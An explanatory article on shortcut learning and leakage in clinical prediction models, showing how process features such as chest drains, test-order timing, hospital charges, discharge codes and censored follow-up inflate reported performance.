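# Shortcut learning from features that reflect how AI systems and their data are used

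## What a shortcut from use is

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model bases its predictions on something that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a general account of the phenomenon. One example is an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass they stand on and fails when the cow is on a beach.

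Shortcuts from use exist only because someone has already dealt with the case, whereas grass is part of the scenery. When a doctor orders a test or an editor moves an item to the top of a page, the act leaves a mark in the data. A model can predict well from such marks while detecting little of the condition its makers care about. The best-documented examples come from medicine.

### A detector that responds to drains

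A lung collapses when air gets into the space between it and the chest wall. A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out, and the tube shows up plainly on an X-ray. Imagine a program for finding collapsed lungs on X-rays whose output depends on a single thing: whether a drain is in the picture. Suppose that 80% of the images with a collapsed lung show a drain. So do 5% of the others, because the drain went in for some other reason or nobody has taken it out yet. For 1,000 patients, 100 of them with a collapsed lung, the counts are:

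| | Drain visible | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 80 | 20 |
| No collapsed lung | 45 | 855 |

The collapsed lung is the *target*, or what the model's makers want it to predict or detect. The drain is a *process feature*, which records what people did about a case rather than the state of the case.

The detector flags 80 of the 100 collapsed lungs, a sensitivity of 80%, and correctly leaves 855 of the 900 other patients unflagged, a specificity of 95%. Such performance is often summarized by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Ties count as half, and chance performance is 0.5. In 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of these pairs, the patient with the collapsed lung has a drain and the other patient doesn't. In another 23%, both or neither have a drain, so the scores tie. The AUROC is therefore 0.76 + 0.115 = 0.875,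 which many developers would consider good enough to publish.

The other usual measures also look respectable. Positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition, is 80 out of 125, or 64%. It depends heavily on how common the condition is, and the same detector would reach 94% if half the patients had a collapsed lung. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the program assigns a risk of 64% to everyone with a drain and 2.3% (20 out of 875) to everyone without one, its calibration on these patients is perfect.

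The 875 patients without a drain include everyone whose collapsed lung is still untreated, the people the program should find. The program gives all 875 the same score, so every comparison within this group is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. It misses all 20 untreated collapsed lungs. Calibration also fails when the program is used where treatment has not begun. In an emergency department where one arrival in ten has a collapsed lung and nobody has a drain yet, it would give every arrival a risk of 2.3%, less than a quarter of the true figure.

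Real detectors also use some features of the lung itself, so their performance drops less. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 0.85 when all the collapsed lungs in the test had drains and 0.77 when none did.

### Core and spurious features

A *shortcut* is a feature that helps prediction in the training data but stops helping, or misleads, under the conditions of intended use. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a formal version. They split the model's input into a core part and a spurious part and compare two distributions, the one that produced the training data and the one the model meets in deployment. With y for the target, their conditions amount to this:

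- in training, P(y | core, spurious) ≠ P(y | core);
- in deployment, P(y | core, spurious) = P(y | core).

During training, the spurious feature carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but during deployment it carries none. Shortcut learning is a predictor's reliance on the spurious feature. On a chest X-ray, the core feature is the lung's appearance. Some collapsed lungs are hard to see, so in the hospital's archive a drain provides extra evidence of a collapse. In the emergency department no patient has a drain, so the feature never varies and carries no information.

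The definition has a gap, and there is no settled formal definition to replace it. If the core feature completely determines the target, no other feature can add anything, so none qualifies as spurious. Yet networks do rely on such redundant features, as experiments described below show. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) errs, if anything, in the other direction, defining shortcuts so broadly that, wherever a core feature exists, any model with an accuracy strictly between zero and one has a shortcut feature.

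Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts by how they perform on tests, which is less elegant but closer to practice. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task. The network could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or position. All three work equally well on new pictures from the same source, so no test on such pictures can distinguish them. The network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the shapes.

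Most published performance figures come from a kind of test that cannot detect the shortcut. A developer splits one archive at random into training and test images, so drains appear in about 80% of the positives and 5% of the negatives in both sets, and the held-out images give the same 0.875.

### Why training does not separate the two

Supervised training usually adjusts a model to make its average error on the training examples as low as possible. That average does not depend on why a feature is predictive. In *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out that, for hospital records, the average does not distinguish signs of the patient's state from signs of the clinicians' existing judgment.

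The drain example shows how much a shortcut can reduce a model's error. A standard measure of error is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If 10% of patients have a collapsed lung, a model that gives every patient a 10% probability has an average log loss of 0.325. Also using whether each patient has a drain, and nothing else, reduces this by nearly half, to 0.177.

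Yang and colleagues prove the general case for a target W, features A that record actions, and remaining inputs V. Adding A to V lowers the best achievable log loss by exactly I(W; A | V), the information that A gives about W beyond what V already gives. So whenever A adds information, any model whose loss exceeds the best achievable by less than this amount must depend on A. The theorem does not assume that the network is biased toward easy features or that its engineers were careless. However, it concerns optimal prediction and does not guarantee that a particular training run gets close to the best achievable loss.

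A recorded action carries information about a condition when its frequency differs between patients who have the condition and those who do not. Suppose clinicians suspect the condition in a share b₁ of patients who have it and b₀ of those who do not, and take the action for a share q₁ of the patients they suspect and q₀ of the rest. If the action depends on the condition only through their suspicion, the difference in frequency is (q₁ − q₀)(b₁ − b₀). For example, if clinicians suspect the condition in 90% of patients who have it and 10% of those who do not, and order a test for 80% of suspected patients and 20% of the others, the difference is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The difference is zero if clinicians cannot tell the two groups apart or if a protocol requires the test for everyone. Even when there is a difference, the action adds nothing if the model's other inputs already contain everything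 the clinicians based their suspicion on.

### The pull of the simpler feature

Networks also rely on shortcuts that, unlike those described so far, add no information. Geirhos and colleagues point to two causes in how networks learn. The usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor that works. The standard training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, improves the model in small steps on batches of examples and favours simple functions.

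Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested how strongly networks prefer simple features. They built datasets in which a feature is simpler if a boundary needs fewer straight pieces to get the best accuracy possible from that feature alone. Some features needed one piece, while others, with positive and negative examples alternating in five or seven bands, needed several. After training, they scrambled one group of features at a time across the test examples. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex ones had no effect. This held even with 249 complex features and a single simple one.

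They found the same with pictures. Each image joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a small photograph of a car or a truck from CIFAR-10, and either half was enough, or nearly enough, to classify the image. Four well-known image networks used only the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs on their own with 95.4% accuracy.

In their most surprising result, a simple feature gave the right answer 95% of the time and the complex features did so 100% of the time. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on the test data. With the simple feature removed, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100%.

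It is unclear how far this carries over to real data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the evidence of extreme bias came from semi-synthetic images because "feature" had no general, rigorous definition. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the digit-and-photograph task and reports that networks do attend to the photograph, if one takes their top-ranked components as the features that matter. The chest X-ray figure of 0.77 without drains also counts against the extreme version, since a network that had learned only drains would have scored 0.5. A drain is plausibly "simpler" than the faint edge of a collapsed lung, but that is a guess, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the spurious features in real data are simple.

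Two papers have since proved part of this in simplified settings. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a two-layer network whose true target depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is useful alone. A third input agrees with the target most of the time. They prove that training picks up the third input first, and exponentially fast. The network soon classifies most examples with a wide margin, those examples stop producing much error, and learning of the true rule slows to almost nothing. Accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut holds and to zero where it does not. The full proof requires exceptions to the shortcut to become vanishingly rare as the number of inputs grows. When exceptions keep a constant share, preliminary evidence in the paper suggests that the network eventually learns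 the true rule too, without forgetting the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, in another simplified setting, that a spurious feature that is common and strong enough grows faster than the core feature early in training.

The training procedure also affects whether a model learns a shortcut. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares optimisers on images of digits in which one pixel gives away the label. Gradient descent's tendency to learn the dominant feature helped while the pixel was faint and the digit dominated, but hurt once the pixel was bright.

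*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression and finds that more data can move a network away from a shortcut or towards one. Describing a candidate model takes a fixed number of bits, and each label it predicts imperfectly takes some extra bits. The model with the smallest total is preferred. With few examples, the fixed part dominates, which favours the simple model. If the complex model takes 5,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per label, its total becomes smaller only after 100,000 examples. In experiments on coloured digits, where shape was the core feature and colour the shortcut, networks moved from colour to shape as the data grew. Another set-up added watermarks that were complicated to learn but improved prediction in the training environments, and with enough data the networks moved on from shape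 to the watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across the configurations tested, though the task was semi-synthetic and its features were neatly separate.

More data of the same kind can lead a model to drop a shortcut that predicts less well than the core feature. But where a process feature, such as a drain or a test order, adds real information about the archive's patients, a bigger archive makes the model more likely to use it.

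### Four problems that look alike

Yang and colleagues, in their framework for evaluating clinical models, distinguish four of the faults that can make a prediction from medical records look better than it is or mean something other than it seems to.

Leakage is the use of information that would not have been available at the time of prediction. For example, a hospital assigns diagnosis codes at discharge. If a model is given the code for a collapsed lung to make a prediction dated to the day of admission, it is using something nobody knew that day. Leakage can be fixed mechanically by rebuilding the record as it stood at the time of prediction and giving the model only that record.

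Some inputs are available when the model makes its prediction but reflect a clinician's judgment. Examples are a chest drain already in place when the X-ray is taken, an unplanned blood test, and blood pressure readings taken more often than usual. If a buyer wants the model to flag patients before anyone suspects a problem, the inputs won't yet contain that judgment. This is why one early sepsis model scored far worse once evaluators dropped the predictions made after clinicians had begun planning treatment. Deleting orders from the inputs may not be enough, because clinicians who suspect a problem also take extra measurements. Developers have to trace where each input came from and test the model at the stage of care where hospitals will use it.

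People's actions can also affect the labels. Suppose the archive counts a lung as collapsed only if somebody treated it. The 20 untreated cases in the example then become negatives. The drain detector now flags all 80 remaining positives and correctly leaves 875 of the 920 negatives unflagged. Its AUROC rises from 0.875 to 0.976, although the detector is the same and the labels are worse. Removing drains from the images would not fix this, because the labels would still describe what doctors did. Yang and colleagues do not dismiss such targets (the time of the first antibiotic is a legitimate thing to predict), but they ask developers to state what the target means and how it was confirmed.

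Finally, treatment can change the outcome. If the target is death and drains save lives, patients with drains may have a low death rate even though their condition is dangerous. A model trained on their records estimates risk under observed care, which is the probability of the outcome given the treatment people tend to receive. This differs from risk under a specified treatment, or under none, which can only be estimated with causal assumptions that cannot be established from predictive accuracy.

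Checking timestamps reveals only the late information, so a study can truthfully report that it found no leakage and still have any of the other three problems.

### Legitimate for one use, a shortcut for another

Process features can be legitimate inputs. A ward that wants to rank patients already under treatment by their risk of complications has good reason to use the drain, the test orders and the consultations, because they are informative and will be present when the model runs, as they were in training. The same inputs become a shortcut when a vendor presents the resulting score as evidence that the model finds patients whom doctors have missed.

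Yang and colleagues state this precisely. Let B be the clinicians' existing assessment and V the model's other inputs. If the recorded actions add no information about the target beyond B and V, then neither does the model's output. The model can therefore make a real improvement over a model without access to the actions, while adding no information to what the clinicians already think. Its output may still be useful, for instance to a night doctor who has never met the patient. The condition can fail, for example when the action itself alters the outcome or reflects a fact about the patient that the assessment left out.

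The same dependence on use also appears outside hospitals. Tanaka and colleagues predict which of several optimisation algorithms will do best on a given problem, using measurements of the function to be minimised. Some algorithms only compare candidates to find which has the lower value, so stretching the scale of the values doesn't change their behaviour. A model that used all the measurements explained 85% of the variation in these algorithms' performance on the original test problems, but only 23% after the researchers stretched the scale, even though the algorithms performed the same as before. A model restricted to measurements that stretching doesn't affect explained 45% both times. Other algorithms use the values themselves to search, so the scale is relevant to predicting their performance.

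Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on the target and the conditions of use, so a developer cannot approve a list of inputs once and for all. Yang and colleagues conclude that a clinical model which mainly helps to sort patients after clinicians have recognised a problem should be restricted to that use until somebody has tested it at the earlier stage, before clinicians recognise the problem.

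## Orders, charges and late entries in medical records

### From a patient's state to a model's input

Most rows in an electronic health record exist because somebody did something, just as a chest drain appears on an X-ray because somebody put it there. Suppose a hospital patient with a bloodstream infection develops a fever and becomes confused. A nurse notices and calls a doctor, who suspects an infection and orders a white blood cell count. The hospital's software stores the name of the test and the time of the order, and the laboratory adds the result an hour later. Years afterwards, a developer turns these rows into inputs for a model: the result, the hour, the number of tests in the past day, or whether the patient had the test at all.

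Only the test result describes the patient's blood. Because the other inputs record what the doctor did, they also reflect what the doctor knew, including things nobody typed in, such as how ill the patient looked. Even the presence of a row in the data might depend on a nurse having noticed something.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, pair each possible observation O with a selection variable S, which equals 1 if somebody records O and 0 otherwise. Clinicians often measure something because they suspect it is abnormal, so P(O | S = 1) differs from P(O | S = 0), and the recorded values do not represent untested patients. S can depend on the disease and earlier results, but also on the hospital, the clinical team, or whether the patient arrived by ambulance.

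Sicker patients leave more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Anaesthetists grade patients by their general health before an operation. Patients in class 4, who have severe, life-threatening disease, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A program could therefore tell many of the sick patients from the healthy ones just by counting the rows in their records.

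In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) call data "clinician-initiated" if they exist because of a clinician's judgment about a particular patient. Ordering a blood test for one patient in the middle of the night reveals such a judgment, but running the same test on everyone in a ward each morning is routine and does not. The test result is not clinician-initiated in either case, because the doctor does not choose it.

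### The hour of a blood test

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) compared how well a test's timing and its result predict survival. The study used the records of 669,452 patients, who were all those treated at two large Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005, except the very old and those of unknown age or sex. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records listed the patient as alive three years after that year ended.

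For each of 272 laboratory tests, the researchers picked one of each patient's results at random and looked up the previous test of the same type, if there was one. This gave 8.9 million observations. They compared two kinds of model, both of which included age, sex and race. One also used the result and the laboratory's flag for an abnormally high or low value. The other also used the hour and day of the order and the time since the previous test, if there was one.

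For 233 of the 272 tests, the mere presence of an order was associated with whether the patient survived, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had any of 211 of these tests were more likely to die, and blood gas tests were among those most strongly associated with death. Patients who had any of the other 22 were less likely to die. These included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

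The white blood cell count shows how timing can outweigh a result. Taken alone, the result behaves as one would expect: 94.3% of patients with a normal count survived, against 86.7% of those with a low count and 87.9% of those with a high one. The picture changes when normal results at unusual times are set beside abnormal results at ordinary times:

| Timing compared | Normal count, unusual time | Low count, ordinary time | High count, ordinary time |
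|---|---|---|---|
| 4 am against 4 pm | 85.4% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Sunday against Wednesday | 87.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Under a day since the last count against at least a year | 78.9% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

A patient with a normal blood count at 4 am was more likely to die than a patient with an abnormal count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely see healthy people at 4 am, so the hour of a test can help predict death even though it doesn't affect health. A test order reflects the doctor's view of the whole patient, not just the one property of the blood that the test measures. A doctor who repeats a test within a day is usually worried about the patient, whatever the first result was.

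The hour of a test also indicates where the patient was, because early-morning tests come mostly from hospital inpatients. Controlling for clinical setting reduced the association between hour and survival but did not eliminate it.

The pattern extended well beyond white blood cells. Agniel and colleagues could build models from two consecutive tests for 210 of the test types. In 174 of these, the result, the timing or both improved on survival predictions based on age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did in 118 test types, which is 68% of the 174 and 56% of all 210. The interval between the two tests was the best single predictor for 76 test types, the result for 56 and the hour for 47. Timing did even better for readmission within 30 days, where it was more predictive than the result in 56 of 70 test types.

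These comparisons set one test's result against that test's timing. A model with a patient's diagnoses, drugs and full set of results would have far more information about the patient, and timing might add much less. Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept the models simple to isolate the two kinds of information, and did not try to predict survival well. They also note that some laboratory values vary naturally over the day, so part of the hour's predictive value may be biological. The study shows that the timing of orders carries a great deal of information about outcomes, but it did not test how much of that information a full-scale clinical model would use.

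### Predictions from a hospital bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained neural networks on hospital bills, which list what a hospital did and used but contain no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The paper reproduces one heart-attack patient's first-day charges, which include an electrocardiogram, two tests for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases), aspirin, heparin and a room with continuous heart monitoring. A doctor could probably guess the diagnosis from this list.

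The data covered 42.9 million admissions of more than one day at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The researchers trained models on three sets of inputs, each of which contained the one before:

- age, gender, race, marital status and type of insurance;
- also the month, source and type of admission, and the specialty of the admitting doctor;
- also every charge up to the end of the first calendar day.

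They compared the results with those of a well-known model from 2018 that used full records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results, from two hospital systems. The AUROCs of the model with charges and of this benchmark were:

| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of about a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

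The charge model used much less data and computing time than the benchmark. It had roughly 100 events per admission, while the benchmark had more than 200,000 data points per patient. A patient who arrived at 11.30 pm contributed half an hour of charges, whereas the benchmark always had 24 hours of data. The benchmark's developers had also spent over 200,000 hours of processor time searching for a good design, while each charge model trained in under a day.

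Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call the charge model's shortfall modest. That seems fair for readmission and long stays. For death, it depends on how one interprets the AUROC. Among pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the charge model scored the survivor higher in about 11%, and the benchmark did so in about 5%. By that measure, using full records removed more than half of the errors.

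A bigger difficulty is that the two models were trained and tested on different patients. The benchmark's hospitals, years and observation periods also differed from those in the billing data, and any of these differences can change an AUROC. Even on the same patients, two models can reach similar scores using different information. Measuring how much the full-record model depended on clinicians' actions would require training three models on the same admissions, one on the actions, one on the measurements and one on both. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues could not do this because the billing database contains no measurements.

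It is also unclear how much of the 0.89 came from first-day decisions. According to the paper, simpler models with only demographic and admission details captured most of the benchmark's performance on all three outcomes. An 85-year-old admitted as an emergency is at higher risk than a 30-year-old admitted for planned surgery, and a model can predict this without information about a clinician's judgment. Some charges are also for routine work. The researchers could not label which charges came from a doctor's judgment and could only infer routine practice from how often a pattern of charges occurred.

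The experiment with heart-attack patients gives a hint of what the charge model had learned. The researchers trained one model only on heart-attack admissions, then tested it and the general model on heart-attack admissions from 2018. The specialised model did better, although it had a small fraction of the training data. The researchers attribute this to the same charge meaning different things for different diagnoses. In their view, a departure from the usual treatment is informative when the diagnosis is known, but a model for all patients must first infer the diagnosis the doctors suspect.

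This fits the idea that the models depend on clinicians' diagnoses, but a small network that has to cover every kind of admission may also have too little capacity for the details of one disease. The researchers also identified the heart-attack patients by billing group, which a hospital settles after discharge. To use the specialised model on the first day, a hospital would need another way to identify these patients, which Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues acknowledge is a key challenge.

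They conclude that a model meant to guide decisions about individual patients should first outperform one that uses only clinicians' actions. The published figures of 0.89, 0.71 and 0.82 are at best a rough guide for a hospital with different patients, so it is more useful for developers to compare their model with a process-only baseline trained on their own data.

They still see uses for models built on clinicians' actions. A hospital could use one to estimate how many seriously ill patients it has and plan beds and staff, since it doesn't matter for that purpose whether the doctors already know who is seriously ill. Patients might want to see their prognosis as a number. A third use relies on the shortcut itself. If a model trained on doctors' actions gives a patient a low risk of a clot in the lung and a model that reads the scan gives a high one, either the image model is wrong or the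 doctors have missed something, and somebody should look again.

Lasko and colleagues add that human experts use process information too. A radiologist, for example, wants to know who ordered a film and why. Removing every such pattern from a model might make it more stable across hospitals, but it could also ruin its performance. This is a reasonable defence of using orders as inputs where doctors have already acted.

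### Codes that coders write after discharge

Unlike a troponin order placed on the first day, discharge codes are not available until the stay is over, so using them to predict events during that stay is leakage. Hospitals in many countries take these codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), largely for billing. The final list can include septic shock and cardiac arrest for a patient who arrived with nothing worse than abdominal pain and later developed both.

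Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how well models appear to predict death in hospital from an admission's ICD codes alone, without age, vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients from a Boston hospital, and 2.0% of these admissions ended in death. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.976, and two methods based on decision trees reached 0.971 and 0.973. These scores were higher than those of published models that used many more inputs from the same database.

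Some of the codes behind the predictions, such as the one for brain death, already make the risk of death obvious, so a warning based on them is of no use to a hospital. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by about 113, and one for palliative care by about 98. The tree-based models relied heavily on the codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders.

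An odder code, for a superficial injury to the surface of the eye, ranked 17th in importance in one of the tree-based models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor complaints when the patient is otherwise stable, which would make the code a sign of low risk. If so, the code is entered late and also reflects what staff had time to attend to.

The researchers had split the admissions by date into training and test sets. This common precaution does not help here, because the later admissions also have discharge codes.

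Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 studies that built prediction models from MIMIC-IV or its predecessor MIMIC-III, starting with the most cited per year. Ninety-two predicted something that happened during the same admission, and 37 of those (40%) used that admission's ICD codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it.

The count doesn't measure how much each of the 37 results was inflated. Some codes, such as those for long-standing diabetes, describe things that doctors knew on arrival, and a model that used codes alongside hundreds of other inputs may have depended on them only a little. The experiment doesn't separate old diagnoses from new ones, so it shows how good a leaky model can look but doesn't measure how much leakage a typical study contains. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that private hospital datasets are at least as bad, since outsiders can't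 check them, but they say they have no evidence for this.

Written notes can leak in the same way. *From Sentiment to Signal* discusses models that use the tone of clinical notes in intensive care. If a study compares notes written shortly before death with notes written shortly before discharge, phrases about comfort care or family meetings will separate the two groups very well, because they record a decision that staff and family have already made. The paper recommends checking that each note was written before the time of prediction, and reporting results that exclude the last 24 hours and the last 48 hours of each stay. It acknowledges that, for patients who die, these exclusions may also remove warnings that a useful model should find.

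### Blood-pressure drugs before a diagnosis of high blood pressure

A published dispute about a hypertension model shows how an input can be available at prediction time and still reveal the answer. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, used records covering almost the whole population of Maine to predict who would receive a first diagnosis of high blood pressure in the following year. They built the model on 823,627 people, with inputs from 2013 and diagnoses from 2014, and tested it on 680,810 people one year later. Its AUROC was 0.917 on the first group and 0.870 on the second, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for earlier models. According to the paper, the model was already in use in Maine.

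The discussion of what drove the predictions focused on chronic diseases, mental illness and social conditions. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, checked the full ranking of inputs in the appendix and found that prior treatment was among the top predictors. Five of the top six inputs were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all common drugs for high blood pressure.

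Ye and colleagues excluded people with an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, but identified them by diagnosis codes alone. A patient who had taken lisinopril for years but whose doctor had never entered the code counted as free of the disease. When a doctor finally entered the code, the patient was recorded as a new case, and a model that had predicted it was scored as correct.

The dates in the paper suggest another way that old cases may have been counted as new. The dataset covered visits from January 2013 onwards, so a search for earlier diagnoses could go back one year for the first group and two years for the second. People counted as new cases made up 11.2% of the first group and 8.8% of the second. The longer search could explain the lower share by having removed more old cases, but the second group was also much younger, which would lower the share anyway.

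Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues call this data leakage, meaning that the outcome is hidden in an input. The prescriptions don't meet the stricter definition, which covers only late information, because they came from the year before the diagnosis and were in the record when the model ran. The problem is that the model is meant to forecast high blood pressure, but a doctor who sees lisinopril on a patient's drug list will usually conclude without a model that the patient already has it.

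The letter also gives an example of leakage in the strict sense. In its model for predicting which COVID-19 patients would go into intensive care, one input recorded whether the patient had been on a mechanical ventilator, which usually happens only after admission to intensive care. Without that input, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of flagged patients who went into intensive care fell from 49% to 17%.

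Nobody has published the equivalent figure for the hypertension model, so the size of the effect there is unknown. The drugs also treat other conditions, such as heart failure and angina, so some of the people taking them may really have developed high blood pressure later. Among people aged 65 or over, the model's AUROC was only 0.744, which suggests that part of its overall AUROC came from telling older people from younger ones. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for a new AUROC with the leak removed. The journal invited the original paper's corresponding author to reply but got no response.

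### Records that stop at different points

A developer can also reveal the label through the choice of which part of each record to use. Lasko and colleagues describe a common case in which the developer uses the records of patients who develop sepsis only from admission until onset. Patients who never develop sepsis have no onset, so the developer uses their whole stay.

Suppose that sepsis always begins on day 3, that everyone else goes home on day 7, and that each patient has one blood test a day. The septic patients then have three tests in their data and the others have seven, so a model that counts tests would achieve an AUROC of 1.0 on these data without using any test results. But on the third day on the ward, every patient has had three tests, so the count can't distinguish those with sepsis. Real stays vary in length, so the count would separate the groups less cleanly, but anything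 that tends to happen late in a stay has the same effect. Lasko and colleagues cite weaning a patient from a ventilator, which typically happens near discharge and so appears more often in the longer records.

This mistake can happen even when no input is late in the ordinary sense. Every test in the example happened before the end of the patient's window, but the windows end for different reasons depending on the patient's label. Choosing the same prediction times for both groups, such as noon on each day of the stay, removes this difference.

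*Temporal bias in case-control design* identifies a related fault in studies that compare people who have a disease with people who do not. Researchers who collect data from shortly before diagnosis give too much weight to features that appear close to the outcome. Those features may not be in the record yet when a doctor wants to predict the disease years ahead.

### When follow-up ends on a fixed date

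The 2026 paper *Pitfalls of Administrative Censoring in Survival Models with Time-Indexed Inputs* (Xu, Dai and colleagues) describes a version of the problem for long-term predictions. Suppose a model predicts from a mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years, and the hospital extracted its cancer data in 2020. A mammogram from 2019 has at most about a year of follow-up. If cancer appears in that year, the image counts as a positive. If not, nobody knows whether the woman will stay free of cancer for five years, so the image can't count as a negative. Statisticians call such an unknown outcome censored, and they call the censoring administrative when it results from a study's fixed end date.

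A small example shows what this does to an AUROC. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 mammograms from January 2015 and 4,000 from January 2019, follow-up ends in early 2020, and 1% of the women develop cancer each year in both groups:

| | Cancer within five years | Known to be cancer-free at five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 images | 50 | 950 |
| 2019 images | 40 | 0 |

A model that only distinguishes newer images from older ones, and gives the newer ones the higher risk, would score the 40 cancers from 2019 above every negative and the 50 from 2015 the same as every negative. Its AUROC would be 40/90 + ½ × 50/90 = 0.72, even though the risk of cancer was the same in both years and the model does not measure it.

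For this to happen, the model must be able to estimate when the image was taken. This is often possible because hospitals replace machines and change their settings. Xu and colleagues tested it on 25,511 screening mammograms taken between 2013 and 2020. A network trained to estimate the year from the image alone reached an AUROC of 0.83.

They then trained the same kind of cancer-risk network twice on the same images, first with outcomes up to August 2020 and then up to August 2025. With the shorter follow-up, 86% of the images were too recent for anyone to confirm five cancer-free years. Ranking the images by date alone gave a five-year AUROC of 0.96, and the network, which never received the date, scored 0.86. With the longer follow-up, the date alone scored 0.55 and the network 0.68.

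With the shorter follow-up, the network's AUROC was also higher for predictions further ahead, rising from 0.71 at two years to 0.86 at five. It is strange for a model to predict the distant future better than the near future, and the pattern disappeared with long enough follow-up.

The fall from 0.86 to 0.68 doesn't measure the shortcut exactly, because the two networks had different training labels and different sets of negatives. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of images with the same outcome status and similar follow-up times. A network that doesn't use the date should rank the later image higher in about half of these pairs. For five-year risk, the first network did so in 58% of pairs and the second in 49%. The first network therefore tended to rank later images higher, but was far from ranking them by date alone. The evidence comes from a single cohort.

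Simulations in the same paper tested possible remedies on data in which no input was related to the event. In one set-up, a model reached a five-year AUROC of 0.73 using only traces of the date. Reweighting the records, a standard statistical correction for censoring, lowered it only to 0.70, because weights can't supply missing negatives. Either extending the follow-up or dropping the records that were too recent lowered it to 0.50.

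Dropping recent records worked less well in a second set-up, in which patients counted as event-free only up to their last documented visit, as in the mammography data. There it reduced the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.63, while longer follow-up reduced it to 0.51. Xu and colleagues recommend that a study predicting n years ahead have at least n years of possible follow-up after its latest input. They add that the date isn't always a shortcut, because later records do carry a higher risk if a disease really becomes more common or screening starts to find more of it.

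### What a timestamp check catches

To rebuild a record as it stood at the time of prediction, a developer has to know when each item was added. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored the item, because other dates can be misleading. For example, coders add the "present on admission" flag after they have assigned a condition's code, so the flag does not show that the code was available on the first day.

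Checking whether each input existed when the prediction was due removes discharge codes, and it removes ventilator data from the prediction of intensive care. It keeps the blood-pressure prescriptions, since doctors wrote them the year before. It also keeps the mammograms, because each image existed in time and the problem was in the follow-up.

Some authors use "label leakage" broadly, to include information that is available at the time of prediction but too close to the answer. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a practical guide for developers, gives the example of predicting death as staff disconnect a ventilator because the family has decided to withdraw care. Lasko and colleagues include fever and a fast heartbeat in the hours when sepsis is already obvious to staff but not yet formally labeled. *A framework for understanding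 label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that the common rule against "time machines" is not nuanced enough to avoid the problem.

For orders, a strict check can make the problem worse. In the example of the patient with the infection, if the doctor orders the white blood cell count at 4 am, the model runs at 4.30 and the laboratory stores the result at 5, the check correctly keeps the order and removes the result. The model then has evidence of the doctor's suspicion but not the measurement that might confirm or dispel it. If the count comes back normal, the doctor may rule out the infection, but Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues warn that a model that has learned from orders may continue to report a high risk until the doctor's next actions are recorded. A doctor who trusts the model might then order more tests, which would add more signs of suspicion to the record.

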